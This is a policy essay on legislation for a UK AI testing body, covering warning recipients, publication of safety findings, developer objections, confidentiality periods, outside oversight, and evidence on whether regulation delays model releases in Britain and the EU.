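A harm test like the CMA's lets officials deal with situations that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the Act. They can decide, for example, that a small loss of sales matters less than a warning to 200 hospitals. But weighing harm takes time, and a developer with good lawyers can dispute every step. A closed list of recipients and purposes is faster. An official who discovers a dangerous flaw can check the list and send the warning immediately, but only if the list includes the right recipient.

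For urgent warnings, the Act could list permitted recipients, including the NCSC, the NIS regulators and "any developer whose model the body reasonably believes to share the weakness". Officials could then warn those developers without relying on the public interest defence. Ministers could add recipients by regulation but, as with HSSIB, not for a single incident. Publication is less urgent and affects the developer more, which justifies the extra time a harm test takes.

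### A duty to publish findings

Under a duty to publish, staff would not have to decide whether to embarrass a developer whose next model they want to test, and the developer would have little reason to resent them for obeying the law. The body would also have to publish results for every model it tested.

The duty could do harm if Parliament wrote it badly. Publishing only that a model completed seven of 10 stages of an attack would show criminals what it can do, and would mislead buyers if the model's safeguards would normally have stopped the attack. Officials might also run fewer difficult tests, or write vaguer conclusions, to avoid publishing awkward findings.

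A narrower duty would avoid most of this. The body would have to publish, within say 30 days of launch, which risks it had tested for, its overall conclusion on each and whether the developer had fixed the serious weaknesses. It could withhold information that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but would have to state what kind of information it had withheld and why, as developers must in California. The entry for the invented model might read: "The model completed most of a simulated network attack. Testers defeated its safeguards within a day, and the developer has since fixed the flaw." A hospital could use that entry, and it would not help anyone repeat the attack.

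### Notice, objections and disputes

A developer that sees the findings first can point out that the body tested an old version or switched off a filter by mistake. The CMA's dispute with Meta over GIPHY shows how much time a regulator can lose if it consults badly. Advance notice also gives the developer time to lobby ministers, seek an injunction or announce a more flattering version of the findings. The ten business days' notice that the FCA proposed to give firms would take up a third of a six-week test.

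Five working days' notice might be enough, with silence counting as no objection. The Act could limit objections to errors of fact and confidential information, so a developer could not block a conclusion merely because it disagreed. The developer could publish its disagreement alongside the findings. An urgent warning to a listed recipient should need no notice, though the body would normally tell the developer about the flaw at the same time.

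If the two sides still disagree, the body could make the final decision, subject to judicial review. This is quick and leaves the judgement to people who understand the tests, but the body would be judging its own work. Ministers know more about national security and answer to Parliament, but they also negotiate investment with the same companies, and outsiders could reasonably suspect that the prospect of a new data centre had influenced the decision. A tribunal would be more independent, but the ordinary FOIA route takes far too long when a newer model may replace the one in dispute within months.

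Parliament could instead require a tribunal to hear these disputes in private within ten working days, with a technical expert on the panel. The body would withhold the disputed passages until then and publish the rest. People who want more disclosure should also be able to go to the tribunal. Under the *Morrissey* ruling, a hospital trust that wanted the body to use a gateway would have to go to the High Court, while the developer could object to disclosure through the body's own procedure.

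### When secrecy ends

Fixed end dates would spare officials from defending secrets that no longer matter. Secrecy about a launch date can simply end when the developer announces the model. The Act also needs an end date for models that are never launched, or the existence of a cancelled product might stay secret for as long as the company survived. Two years, the period in one of OpenAI's contracts with private testers, would be a sensible limit for information other than trade secrets.

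"Until fixed" is a less clear limit for a weakness, because someone has to decide when a flaw counts as fixed. A developer can update a model on its own servers within hours, but if it has released the weights, people who downloaded the old version can keep using it for years. The method of exploiting the flaw may work on a competitor's product too. The weakness should therefore stay confidential until the body certifies that publication no longer creates a serious risk. If the body refuses, it should have to reconsider every six months. Some methods would stay secret indefinitely under this test, but the body would have to give its reasons each time it refused.

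Safeguard designs should stay protected for as long as the developer relies on them. A developer could prolong this protection by claiming that every new filter is based on an old one, so the Act might require the developer to apply for renewal every two years and explain what it still uses from the old design.

### Parliament and vetted researchers

When a body withholds information from the public, somebody outside it should be able to check whether the published account is fair. The Intelligence and Security Committee can read classified material and handle it securely, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, and only people the Prime Minister nominates can join it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focuses more on companies and consumers. But developers might hesitate to trust a committee that can publish papers under parliamentary privilege, as the Treasury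 Committee did with the report on RBS's treatment of small businesses.

The outside experts who checked the FSA's long report on RBS for the same committee offer a better model. A select committee could appoint two security-cleared technical experts to read a sample of an AI body's files each year. They would report publicly on whether the body had omitted anything important, without revealing what it was. The committee would need to choose them carefully, because advisers who hoped to work for a developer would have a reason to be lenient.

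Vetted researchers could repeat the test as well as check a report. Parliament has already created a similar system for government data in the Digital Economy Act 2017. Accredited researchers analyse de-identified records in approved secure settings, and staff normally check the results before release. An AI body could let accredited researchers test a model on the body's premises without giving them the safeguard design. If one team gets seven stages and another gets four, the public should know that the measurement is uncertain.

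Every additional researcher could leak, and the field is small enough that many candidates will have worked for a developer or hope to. Researchers who depend on the body for access may also become as cautious in public as officials. One protection would be a legal right to publish after launch, with a review limited to the information that the statutory bar covers. Independent testers who can't publish are in practice the developer's consultants, so Metreweli's proposal would need a rule like this to benefit the public much.

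### Would compulsory disclosure delay British releases?

Ministers' main argument against compulsory testing is that Britain could lose access to models. Smith made a similar point about the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, citing the 7% of releases that were delayed or withheld in Britain. The original research gives that argument some support, but much less than the figure suggests.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, comparing the UK and the EU with the US. Meta had the highest rate of delayed or withheld releases, at about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU, so the UK rate for the other three together must be below 7%.

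The researchers found 68 cases and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. The total probably counts a model withheld from both markets twice, because 11% of releases for the EU (roughly 41) and 7% for the UK (roughly 26) add up to about 68. None of the UK releases, which cover eight years, was the leading model at the time on the researchers' index. The EU waited 71 days for the web application of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, though European developers could use the model immediately through Anthropic's programming interface.

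*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found that data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data, was the main regulatory cause of the delays. A company that breaks these rules may have to change its product before it can lawfully sell it. A duty to let a public body test a model, or to accept publication of the results, would not by itself make the model unlawful to sell. It could still delay a launch that had to wait for the tests to finish. Parliament could avoid this by setting a start date for access and letting the developer launch on schedule.

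The study did not test the effect of compulsory disclosure. The closest comparison is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to give officials detailed information about their models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed releases, but the Commission could not enforce the relevant rules until August 2026, three months after the data end. If companies start launching models later in the EU than in Britain, ministers will have better evidence for their objection. US restrictions could make the comparison hard to interpret. Companies did not delay any public releases in either market in the first five months of 2026, and GovAI suggested that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier than European regulation.

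John Lidiard, a co-author, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should be "calibrated to the risk" that regulation delays access. The study found more delays in the EU than in Britain, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. The researchers thought this was probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, developers may tolerate a demanding rule better than an unclear one. That would be an argument for fixed deadlines and a closed list of recipients, and against leaving the details to regulations that ministers might write years later.

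Besides public launches, Britain could lose AISI's access to prototypes, which GovAI's figures do not cover. Developers that withheld a model from Britain would give up revenue from customers there, but they would lose almost nothing by ending AISI's access. A statutory information power would let the body demand access, but the demand would be harder to enforce against a developer that kept the unreleased model, and the staff who work on it, outside the UK.
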